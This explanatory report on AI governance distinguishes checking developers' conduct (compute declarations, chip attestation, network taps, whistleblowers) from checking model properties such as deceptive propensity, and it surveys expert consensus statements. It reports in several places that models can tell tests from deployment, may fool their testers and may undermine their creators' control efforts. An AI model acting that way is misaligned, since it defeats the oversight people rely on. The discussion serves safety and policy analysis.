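# Verifying AI developers' conduct versus verifying AI systems' properties

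## What is the difference between checking a developer and checking a model?

In AI safety and AI governance, verification means checking whether a claim about AI is true. Some claims are about people and institutions. A company may report how much computing power it used to train a model (the trained program inside a system such as a chatbot), or a government may promise that no laboratory on its territory will release a model before outside testers have examined it. Other claims are about the model itself, for example that it cannot help a novice build a weapon or that it does not lie to its users. Policy papers use "verification" for checking both kinds of claim, often without specifying which.

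Conduct verification means checking whether a developer or state did what it declared or agreed to do. It is needed because a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust its rivals to limit theirs (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). The paper borrows two terms from computer security, calling the party that must show it complied the Prover and the party that checks the Verifier. The Prover can be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The Verifier is a government body or some third party.

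Property verification is checking whether a model has a stated property, such as a capability or a disposition (what the model tends to do across situations, including untested ones). It is needed because training produces abilities and habits that nobody programmed in. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, note that some of these are harmful, unintended and hard to forecast, so someone has to run structured tests, called evaluations, on the model. Shevlane and colleagues write that this might be done by the developer's own staff, outside researchers to whom the developer grants access, or independent auditors.

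One company can therefore play both roles. A developer that tests its own model for deception is checking a model. When it sends the result to a regulator, it becomes a Prover, and the regulator is now asking about the company's conduct, specifically whether it ran that test on that model and reported what it found.

### Two older meanings of the word

In the engineering sense, used in NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification means proving that a finished product conforms to its requirements or specifications. Engineers do this by analysis, inspection, demonstration or test, and they are often the people who built the product. If a result differs from what they expected, they stop, write a discrepancy report and find out whether the fault lies in the product or in how they ran the test. NASA distinguishes this from validation, which means checking that the product does what the customer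 intended in the place where the customer will use it. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits Barry Boehm, writing in 1984, with summarizing the distinction as two questions, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, adopt much the same pair in their glossary.

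Arms-control diplomats, by contrast, use "verification" to mean gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying with it. This is the definition in *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Monitoring by seismic stations, cameras or human inspectors supplies the information, and judging compliance is a further, political step. *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), a report by government experts published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, leaves the final judgement to the states that signed the treaty, even where an international body does the inspecting.

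The largest difference is that a treaty inspector, unlike an engineer testing a valve, has to allow for someone hiding something. UNIDIR counts deterrence among the ways verification works, because a government that fears discovery may decide not to cheat, even if the verification system is imperfect. Planning to test a valve has no such effect on how well it holds. AI models fit neither case well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science backed by 29 governments, cites experimental evidence that some models can distinguish a test from real deployment. An engineer testing such a model therefore has to consider, as an inspector would, that the test may not show how it behaves in deployment.

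The two kinds of verification overlap whenever an agreement contains a technical requirement. If states agree that every large model must meet some specification, then checking whether a state complied includes checking whether its models meet that specification. Baker and colleagues' framework includes one step for checking whether declarations are accurate and another for checking whether the declared models have the required properties.

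### One rule, five claims

An invented rule shows where the line falls. Suppose that several governments agree that no developer may deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations until the model passes an agreed test for deceptive behaviour. (Operations are the individual calculations that chips perform; their total is one common meaning of "compute".) A company declares a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The agreed test puts the model through 1,000 scenarios and allows deceptive answers in at most 1% of them. The testers record four, or 0.4%, and the company releases the model. For the rule to have done its work, five claims must hold:

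1. The training compute was what the company declared.
2. The testers ran the test on this model.
3. The model now in use is the one they tested.
4. The score is within the limit.
5. The score means that the model will rarely deceive in real use.

The first three claims concern conduct. A developer has an obvious motive to understate the compute figure, since a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would escape the rule and need no test. It could also give the testers a milder version of its model than the one it releases. The third claim, that the tested model matches the model in use, can become false without any fraud, because developers keep changing their products. Shevlane and colleagues mention, for example, further training on data that a developer collects during deployment. On all three points, though, somebody at the company knows the truth or could look it up, which is why records,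 inspections and whistleblowers can help.

Checking a claim about training compute means checking the developer's conduct, even though compute is in a sense a property of the model. Compute is part of the model's history, and querying the finished model is a poor way to recover it, so the Verifier has to find out what the company did with its chips. This classification depends more on the evidence needed to check the claim than on how the claim is worded.

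The fourth claim is a measured property. The count of four deceptive answers in 1,000 applies to this model under this protocol, with these scenarios and these graders' definition of deception. Stricter graders might have counted fifteen and failed the model. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) likewise treats its results as measurements relative to a protocol. It infers no intent from them because several incompatible accounts of a model's inner workings can fit the same outputs.

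The fifth claim is an inference from the measurement to a disposition, and statistics can support only part of it. With four deceptive answers in 1,000, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.0%. That interval applies only to scenarios like those in the test. It doesn't cover different requests, longer conversations or situations where money is at stake, and still less a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. "Rarely" also needs a definition, because if the model holds ten million conversations a day, a true rate of 0.4% means 40,000 deceptive ones. Baker and colleagues concede the general point about their own subject, where even a robustly verified compute figure or test score leaves open whether the technical rule addresses the policy concern behind it.

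The fifth claim is closer to validation than to verification in NASA's vocabulary. Unlike the conduct claims, it can't be settled by access to the company's records, because even honest staff may not know whether their model will deceive people next month. The claims are also independent, since a company could lie about its compute and have a truthful model, or follow every clause of the rule and release a deceptive one.

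### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do, and a disposition is what it tends to do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in almost the same words in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, but they call the tendency a "propensity", which is the more common term in the research literature. Shevlane and colleagues (2023) divided the evaluation of extreme risks in the same way, with one set of tests for whether a model is capable of extreme harm and another for whether it has the propensity to cause it.

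Deception is an awkward case because the word can refer to a capability or a disposition. Shevlane and colleagues list it among the dangerous capabilities and describe it as a set of skills: constructing believable falsehoods, predicting how a lie will affect a person, and keeping track of what to withhold. A model needs most of these skills to write a decent spy novel. Whether it uses them against its own users is a matter of disposition. The invented test aims to measure that disposition, but skill can also affect the score. If the graders count only lies that would convince someone, a model may score low because it is honest or because it lies unconvincingly. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, find that many existing tests confuse propensity with capability in this way, and that many ask models what they would do in situations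 where nothing is at stake.

They also give the difference a mathematical form. The usual model of a capability comes from the theory of exam scoring. A test-taker has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty b, and the probability of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and a sets how sharply success rises around the point θ = b. More ability always helps. With a propensity, too much can hurt as well as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each task a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and multiply two such curves:

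P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A rescales the curve so that it peaks at 1 midway between the limits. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best on average. A reckless model picks the 1% chance of $500, an over-cautious one picks the certain $10, and only a model whose tendency lies between the limits picks the best option. For deception in the invented test, there is no lower limit because a model can't be too honest, so the formula reduces to a single curve that falls as the tendency grows.

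In the framework's first trials, across six families of language models, propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted better than either alone. The four tendencies studied were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. But the researchers had used prompts to push the models towards one pole or the other, and a tendency they had just induced is much easier to detect than one nobody put there on purpose. The newer battery from Romero and colleagues covers 28 propensities, including Machiavellianism and the need for power. Its published check compares two language models' labels for the test items, which agree exactly on 30.5% of items and to within one level at both limits on 83.2%. It does not yet estimate the propensity of any AI system.

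A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. Misalignment is mainly a matter of disposition, since two models with the same skills can use them in completely different ways. It matters for safety because it can lead to loss of control, where an AI system operates outside human control and there is no clear way to regain it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by ASIS International, loss of control becomes more likely when systems have goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society.

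Capabilities still matter because they limit how much damage a model can do. A model that cannot deceive people, break into computers or plan more than a few steps ahead is fairly safe whatever its tendencies. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. This lets a developer set dispositions aside while the model is too weak to cause such harm. Once the model is capable enough, the case for its safety has to rest on strong controls against misuse and on evidence about how it will behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds too little evidence about behaviour to determine reliably whether and how today's capabilities and propensities would generalise to loss of control.

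### Auditing the company, the model and the application

The distinction between conduct and properties predates the current debate about treaties. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as an independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence about "an entity's actions or properties", which covers both. It proposes three layers of auditing. Governance audits examine the company's procedures, incentives and division of responsibilities, and its records of how it built the model. Model audits examine the model after its initial training and before release. Application audits examine the products that developers build on the model, and continue for as long as those products are in use.

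Under the invented rule, a governance auditor would ask for the training records, including the compute figure. This requires extensive access to staff, facilities, documents and training data. A model auditor would run the deception test. An application auditor would monitor the released product for evidence of whether the company is still using the model it submitted and whether the score holds up outside the test. One test that Mökander and colleagues recommend, TruthfulQA, asks a model 817 questions from 38 domains, but they warn that even a strong result does not imply truthfulness in a specialised field.

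Governance and model audits correspond closely, but not exactly, to conduct and property verification. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that the layers overlap, since training data, for example, is a legitimate subject for both kinds of audit. Their governance auditor also has a broader task than a treaty inspector, assessing whether the company's procedures are adequate and working with the company to improve them. An inspector cannot count on such cooperation from a Prover who may be cheating. As examples of characteristics for model audits to assess, they suggest performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. Only truthfulness is close to the kind of disposition that matters for misalignment. The examples do not include resistance to shutdown or power-seeking, both of which Shevlane and colleagues listed a few months later.

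## Which kind of verification do the expert consensus documents ask for?

Groups of scientists have published several joint statements on AI risk since 2024, and most of them call for some form of verification. The evidence each request needs shows which kind of verification it calls for. Conduct verification needs evidence from a company's records, chips or staff, while property verification needs a study of the model. Some requests are mixed because they need both.

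### Beijing: limits on what systems may do

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and the West, which Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started in 2023. The second meeting, in March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A red line is an agreed limit on what AI systems may do or what developers may build. The Beijing statement has five, under which no AI system should:

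- have the power to replicate or upgrade itself unless a person explicitly approves and takes part
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other four lines

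All five lines concern systems rather than companies. The lines on self-copying, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is able to do, so a model able to empty a bank's accounts violates the cyberattack line even if it would never do so. Only the line on power-seeking is clearly about what a system does. One advantage of capability limits is that a tester can prove a violation by getting the model to do the forbidden thing once, but these limits can also go out of date quickly. Casper and Mindermann report that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, are increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. Read literally, the cyberattack line may already have been crossed, whatever those models are disposed to do.

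The line on self-improvement also concerns developers' conduct. Casper and Mindermann describe developers that use AI models throughout their organisations, including to develop new models. Whether this crosses the line depends on whether a person approved the work and took part in it. No test of the model can show whether someone did, but the company's records might.

The deception line helps keep tests for the other four lines reliable. If a system can reliably fool its testers about its power-seeking, a clean result on a power-seeking test is very weak evidence that it does not seek power. The signatories therefore made the ability to defeat a test a violation in itself, although the word "verification" does not appear in their statement.

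The expert consensus documents call for governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. They also call for access to global markets to depend on an international audit of each country's rules. Both measures concern conduct, and the audit examines the conduct of states. The documents place the burden on developers to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed" through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This requires a claim about future behaviour, which is harder to establish than a test score.

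### Venice: checking what developers claim

The third IDAIS meeting, in September 2024, focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, a summary from FAR.AI, whose Safe AI Forum project hosted the event. This focus made verification a separate topic. The resulting *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals.

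Under the first, governments would agree on emergency measures such as registering models, reporting incidents and preparing contingency plans. An international body would make sure they adopt these measures, and might later use verification methods to enforce each country's safety framework. This is mostly conduct verification, with a state as the Prover.

The second proposal, a "Safety Assurance Framework", mostly concerns systems' properties. Developers would have to show national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. Limited testing would be enough for weaker models, but the signatories consider it inadequate for stronger ones because "it only gives us a coarse-grained understanding of a model". Above certain capability thresholds, they want a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low.

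The published versions differ on how strict that argument must be. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, calls for "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community". The version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* requires developers to show "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". The AGORA wording suggests a risk calculation like those engineers do for nuclear reactors, while a careful written argument with few numbers might satisfy the version Gardels printed. The difference is large for dispositions, because there is no accepted way to calculate the probability that a model will deceive people.

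The framework also covers the developer's conduct. Safety cases for sufficiently advanced systems would address the developer's incentives and accountability structures, and outside auditors would have access to its "staff, systems and records". Auditors can test the systems, but they need the staff and records to learn whether the developer described its own tests honestly, so the request for access covers both kinds of verification.

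The third proposal is for research into methods that would let states "rigorously verify" that safety claims are "true and valid". The signatories name four things that states should eventually be able to check:

- a developer's evaluation results (mixed)
- whether the mitigations described in its safety case are in place (conduct)
- whether other states comply with the assurance frameworks (conduct, although the frameworks themselves require evidence about models)
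- declarations of significant training runs (conduct)

Under the invented rule, checking an evaluation result would cover the test and its score, but not the fifth claim, that the model will rarely deceive people in real use. The signatories may have meant "valid" to include that claim, but none of the four checks covers it.

The same statement also uses "verification" in its engineering sense. The signatories suggest automatically "verifying that the assumptions of a safety case continue to hold" while a model is running, and shutting the model down if someone uses it outside its intended conditions. They also propose funds for safety and verification research. These funds would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development in the archived text, or to a third of it in the version Gardels printed. Neither version splits the money between methods for checking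 developers and methods for understanding models.

### Shanghai and London: deception, then misuse

Property verification is most prominent in the July 2025 Shanghai statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organisers' summary, describes the statement's subject as AI deception and the possibility that systems escape human control. The signatories wrote that some current systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Since those efforts are the developers' own, the claim is about misalignment in the strict sense.

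They recommend three actions. Governments should require developers to test their advanced models rigorously and to monitor them before and after deployment. The international community should set "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should also work on systems that are safe by design, rather than having safety added at the end. The required tests and the red lines are about models, but a regulator would have to examine a developer's conduct to know that it had done the testing and monitoring. The coordinating body would presumably deal with governments and companies too, which would raise more questions about conduct.

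It is hard to verify that a system will never cross a red line. One confirmed violation proves that it has, but tests without violations can only put an upper limit on how often it might. If a model has no violations in n independent trials, a standard 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. For 1,000 trials that is 0.3%, and, as with the invented deception test, the limit applies only to situations like those in the trials. A red line that is verifiable in practice would therefore need either an accepted rate of violations or some evidence beyond testing.

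The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, turned to misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises a warning that groups with minimal technical capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The signatories' priorities include protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on frontier models and developing "robust evaluation capacities". With the last of these, they are asking for systems' properties to be measured, mainly what a model would enable an attacker to do. The summary lists loss of control among the broader challenges ahead. It calls on states to coordinate prevention but does not mention any request for them to check on one another.

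### Singapore: a narrow definition in a wider report

The two Singapore documents are research agendas. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Casper and Mindermann led the writing of the update, which followed a second conference in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. Both glossaries use "verification" in the engineering sense of checking a system against a specification of how it should behave. Each report's part on verification begins with the question "Does the system meet its specification (behave as desired)?"

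The methods that follow are all ways of studying a model or the software around it. Red teams try to provoke harmful behaviour. Interpretability researchers look inside the model for the causes of its behaviour. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification under stated assumptions. The 2025 edition also includes "model organisms", AI systems in which researchers deliberately create a fault to see whether a safety method can find it.

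All of this is property verification. The contributors write in both editions that quantitative and formal methods cannot yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The proofs they have in mind concern AI-written code and the software that surrounds or contains a model, which falls short of proving that the model is honest. Casper and Mindermann add that the practical value of interpretability remains unclear, and that research into the "psychology" of models may not mature enough to be useful for verification.

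Both editions also contain requests for conduct verification, under other headings. The 2025 contributors wrote that functions built into chips could let compute providers see who is running what, where and how much, and that such hardware might help with "verifying compliance, even for international agreements and across borders". In 2026, Casper and Mindermann extend the audience for this information to regulators, auditors or the other parties to an international agreement. These groups could rely on attestations, which are statements signed by trusted hardware about what it is running. Casper and Mindermann return to the subject in a section on monitoring the wider AI industry. In a note for policymakers, they list hardware that lets companies or even states "prove they are honoring commitments" among the research needs that recur across every area of risk.

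The section on industry monitoring also covers internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Casper and Mindermann observe that developers use their most capable models internally first, without external oversight. They suggest secure infrastructure to make outside authorities more aware of internal uses above a regulatory threshold. This is a request to verify conduct, and it bears directly on misalignment. If a company has AI systems oversee other AI systems, its staff may lose track of how their safety process works, which Casper and Mindermann consider a key risk factor for loss of control. They also want someone to verify a property of the overseeing systems, namely that they are trustworthy.

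Both editions' plans for secure testing mix the two kinds of verification. Ideally, outside evaluators could test a model without direct access to its parameters (the numbers that training produces), and the developer would not know exactly which tests they ran. This would protect trade secrets and make it harder for the developer to prepare the model for a particular test, so the arrangement would guard against bad conduct while measuring a property of the model.

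In 2025, verification techniques were to provide assurance that a system meets its specifications. A small change of wording in 2026 brings the two senses of verification closer together by adding that the techniques should also show that the system "is what its developers claim it to be". A tester who confirms that the model in use is the one the company submitted is checking a claim of this kind. The glossary still has the old definition.

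The contributors borrowed a framework from safety engineering, which explains the documents' engineering emphasis better than their scope does. In that framework, one specifies a system, designs it and then verifies it, so the thing to verify is the product. Scope does explain some of what is missing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* excluded AI policy research in 2025, and Casper and Mindermann kept the exclusion, describing the new edition as "not a policy document". Accordingly, neither edition works out who would inspect whom, or what should happen to a state that cheats. But the exclusion does not explain why the verification sections leave out chips that prove compliance, because designing such chips is technical work and both editions cover it elsewhere.

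Casper and Mindermann return to policy at the end of the 2026 edition, writing that technical solutions need robust policies alongside them and that policymakers could greatly help researchers by establishing "more transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure from frontier developers". In this passage, scientists who want to study models are asking governments to find out more about companies.

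### The United Nations brief: checking actions through compute

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a six-page brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board dated June 2025, has the opposite starting point. The Board is a group of independent scientists, and the brief gives their assessment rather than the UN's position. It defines verification in general as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". For frontier AI, it widens the definition to cover many claims about development and use, including the results of evaluations of a system's "capabilities and propensities". As written, the wider definition covers both kinds of verification.

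The Board narrows it again when it considers what is feasible. It writes that many properties of frontier models "are difficult to verify directly, even by their own developers". Interpretability cannot yet reliably verify a system's inner workings to another party. The Board thinks outsiders could verify, now or soon, the amount and location of compute, how a developer divides it between training and running models, the origin of training data, and compliance with protocols for safety tests and mitigations. All of these are conduct, including compliance with a safety-test protocol, since a developer can follow the protocol fully even if it is a poor one.

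The Board gives four ways of checking such things: human audits, software that keeps hard-to-falsify records, hardware that attests to what developers do, and protection for whistleblowers. It calls compute "one of the most promising areas for verifying actions" of developers, because large-scale AI needs a lot of it, the data centres are hard to hide, and few companies have enough. Under one proposal being discussed, developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out computing power would confirm the notification before granting access to it.

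This would all be difficult between rivals. Conduct verification is the more developed request in the brief, but some experts doubt that its most ambitious form, verification built into chips, can work at all. The Board reports that expert estimates range from "total impossibility" to production at scale in two years at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

The Board's choice makes more sense given its concern about an arms race. The brief opens with tension between major powers, the spread of AI into military systems and strategic instability. A government with those worries wants to know how many chips its rival has and what that rival is training. A government worried about loss of control would instead want to know what the rival's models are disposed to do.

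The word "capacities" in the brief blurs the difference. The Board says verification could provide steps to "verify AI capacities" and increase transparency about "AI capacities and tendencies". In its list of what could be verified, "compute capacities" means chips, energy use and computing power. The other items are protocols, data, location and whether someone is using a system in a particular industry such as healthcare or the military. The list does not include tendencies. A reader who takes "capacities" to mean what a model can do may expect much more from compute monitoring than the Board has described.

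The *International AI Safety Report 2026* asks for neither kind, because it summarises evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations. Its findings can still be used to argue for either. The finding about models that recognise tests, which a press release carried by the news agency AAP highlights, is a reason to develop better tests, but someone who favours conduct verification could equally take it as a reason to rely less on tests and watch developers more closely. The first Singapore report cites the 2025 edition where it suggests that chips might help to verify compliance with international agreements.

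### A statement from inside the laboratories

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, dated 28 July 2026. The statement concerns how fast companies develop frontier AI, which is a matter of conduct, and does not call for an immediate pause. To check whether a company had slowed down, an outsider would look at its training runs, chip use and deployment dates. If the agreed pace depended on how safe the models were, the agreement would also require verifying the models' properties.

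### Does the double meaning exaggerate the agreement?

The distinction between verifying conduct and verifying systems arguably matters, because two governments could endorse the expert consensus on verification and act on it differently. One might monitor data centres while the other pays for interpretability research, and both could quote a consensus document in support. Yet the first may know nothing about any model's dispositions, and the second may not know what its neighbour is training. They would discover their disagreement when one asked to see the other's results.

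Advocates already use "verification" in ways that can confuse the two kinds. The advocacy group Fathom reports growing support for independent verification in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* and concludes that "the 'what' is now widely shared". In the programme it describes, a state sets safety outcomes and independent experts verify whether products meet them. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot of this kind in May. Fathom insists on "real evaluation, not a transparency audit", so it is asking for verification of systems' properties. Much of what the UN Scientific Advisory Board wants is closer to a transparency audit, so its use of the same word does not show that it supports Fathom's plan.

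On the other side of the argument, the Singapore contributors defined verification in a glossary, with a note that the definition applies only to their report, and the UN Board put its definition on the first page. Neither group was hiding a disagreement. Some of the same people also worked on both kinds of document. Stuart Russell helped to found IDAIS, served on the committees behind both Singapore reports and joined the expert roundtable for the UN brief. Robert Trager, a governance researcher at Oxford, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, contributed to the first Singapore report and attended the same roundtable. Both very likely noticed that the word had two meanings.

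A broader definition of verification can also cover both conduct and properties. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes verification as one party's ability to confirm "the actions or claims of another". When a developer says that its model passed a deception test, it is making a claim about both the model and its own work, so an outsider has to check both to verify the claim. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, similarly describes verifiable safety as a joint scientific project, in which researchers from rival countries decide which capabilities to test, what evidence to demand before deployment and how to run independent checks without exposing trade secrets. On this view, the two kinds of verification are parts of the same task. Dong also warns that verification cannot remove politics from the technology, since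 people still have to decide where to draw the red lines.

These points show that the authors were not confused and that the two requests are compatible, but not that the authors agree on what should come first. Casper and Mindermann say that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research in their report, and none of the documents ranks checking developers against checking models. The groups behind the documents also overlap, which makes the documents weaker evidence of wide agreement than the same number from separate groups would be. Bengio, for example, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, helped to found IDAIS and served on both Singapore committees.

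The documents therefore agree only in fairly general terms. Their agreement supports the view that outsiders should be able to check developers' safety claims, but not a promise that monitoring chips will reveal misalignment or that a good test score will satisfy a rival state.

| Document | What it requests | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | Limits on systems, with registration of training runs | Mostly property |
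| IDAIS, Venice, 2024 | Safety cases, plus checks on test results, mitigations and declared training runs | Mixed |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, 2025 | Safety tests and verifiable limits on AI actions | Mostly property |
| IDAIS, London, 2026, as summarised by Tsinghua University | Evaluations and safeguards against misuse | Property, mainly capability |
| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025 | Research on whether systems meet their specifications | Mostly property |
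| Casper and Mindermann, 2026 | The same, with more on hardware and internal deployment | Property, with a larger conduct part |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board, 2025 | Checks on developers' actions, mainly through compute | Mostly conduct |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No specific recommendation | Neither |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Attention to the speed of frontier development, without an immediate pause | Conduct, by implication |

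The expert documents ask for both kinds of verification, and the balance depends on which danger most concerns the experts. Experts most concerned with deception and loss of control ask mainly for evidence about models, while the UN Board, which fears an arms race, asks mainly for evidence about developers. The Venice statement comes closest to asking for both together, but its practical checks concern what developers did and reported. It relies on the safety case to address whether a model will behave well in situations that nobody has tested.

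## How can outsiders check what a developer or a state has done?

Most proposals for verifying conduct begin with chips. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board noted, large-scale AI needs large numbers of them, in data centres that are hard to hide, and an inspector can count them. The other main inputs, training data and algorithms, are harder to track because they are files, which anyone with access can copy and store in almost no space.

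Baker and colleagues compare six inputs to AI by how narrowly each serves large-scale AI and how much physical space it occupies. Electricity needs bulky infrastructure, but nearly every business uses it, so tracking it would mean prying into firms that have nothing to do with AI. High-end AI chips do well on both criteria, so they are the least intrusive of the six to track.

Advanced chips also come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the chips. (A GPU is a graphics processor, the most common kind of AI chip.) A government that wants to track new chips can therefore start at a handful of factories.

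### Four questions for the Verifier

A count of chips shows what a developer could have done. To find out what it did, Baker and colleagues adapt a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Developers and cloud companies first declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they used them for. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips, and large-scale use means running that many for several months. The Verifier then has four questions:

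1. Are the declared uses what the Prover says they are?
2. Do the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires?
3. Do the declarations account for all the use of known data centres?
4. Are there hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips?

If the answer to the first three is yes and to the fourth no, then nobody has broken the rule on a large scale. In practice each answer is uncertain, and a cheat will exploit the most uncertain one. Suppose a set of checks would expose a false declaration 95% of the time, unexplained chip use 80% of the time and a hidden data centre 30% of the time. Against a competent cheat, the overall detection rate is closer to 30% than to 95%.

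The second question is about the AI system's properties, and the other three are about conduct. For the second, Baker and colleagues work out how a Verifier could run an agreed test on the model without stealing it.

### Six layers, and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could answer all four questions without the other layers, so the whole system could still work if one layer failed.

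| Layer | What it can show | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which code, data and model a chip ran, in a signed record | Early versions on sale, probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips or servers fits the declared work | Design stage; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors, with re-running of samples | Whether power use and total computation fit the declared work | Research stage; needs sensors and trusted computers |
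| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that a willing employee knows about | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation, without the Prover's help | Already in operation, but hard for third parties to confirm |

Security features in the chip can provide the most detailed evidence. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software. With confidential computing, two parties feed encrypted data into a program that both have read, and only the result comes out. A chip with both features could issue an attestation that it trained a particular model with particular code and data. The UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions of these features in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

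That pilot involved willing partners, but under an international agreement the Prover would own the chips and might be on good terms with their manufacturer. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this type. Engineers usually can't patch a flaw in the silicon itself, and replacing four million high-end chips would cost about $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), published nine months later, similarly concludes that treaty proposals depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade".

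A network tap is a separate device that reads the data passing along a cable. Both sides can inspect the device, and some versions would work with chips already in use. The volume of data is a problem, since a link between servers can carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose sending the Verifier only hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. Their device would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and compute hashes of the data that passes. The Verifier can later pick some hashes and require the Prover to produce the matching data inside a secure facility.

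The design is attractive for rivals because it has no processor that both sides would have to trust. So far it is a specification, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design is meant to make it infeasible to get the results of a secret computation out through the monitored cables unnoticed, but it wouldn't directly prevent the computation inside the data centre.

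Analog sensors such as power meters are simpler. But a power reading doesn't show which model a chip is training, so Baker and colleagues pair the sensors with trusted computers that re-run samples of the declared work.

The remaining three layers rely on people. The papers announcing the older models GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini named 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and those figures probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Under one scheme that Baker and colleagues outline, the Prover would regularly send relevant staff to an office that the Verifier controls. All visits would be the same length, so that a whistleblower's visit looks like any other. There, employees could read their employer's declarations and report anything that contradicts what they know.

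A government could still confine a violation to a small, loyal and closely watched group. Automation also threatens this layer, because as AI systems do more AI research, fewer people are left who could report a violation. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider personnel too unreliable to be the only means of verifying an agreement, although they value personnel-based schemes as a fast, parallel source of evidence. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, but they also call the effectiveness of these layers unclear.

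They rank inspections, security cameras, satellite images and financial audits lower, as supplements. MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, gives inspections a larger role. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it has reason to want checks that can begin soon. Inspectors like those of the START nuclear treaties could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately. A visit can establish how many chips a building holds, but the racks look much the same whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

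### Re-running parts of a training run

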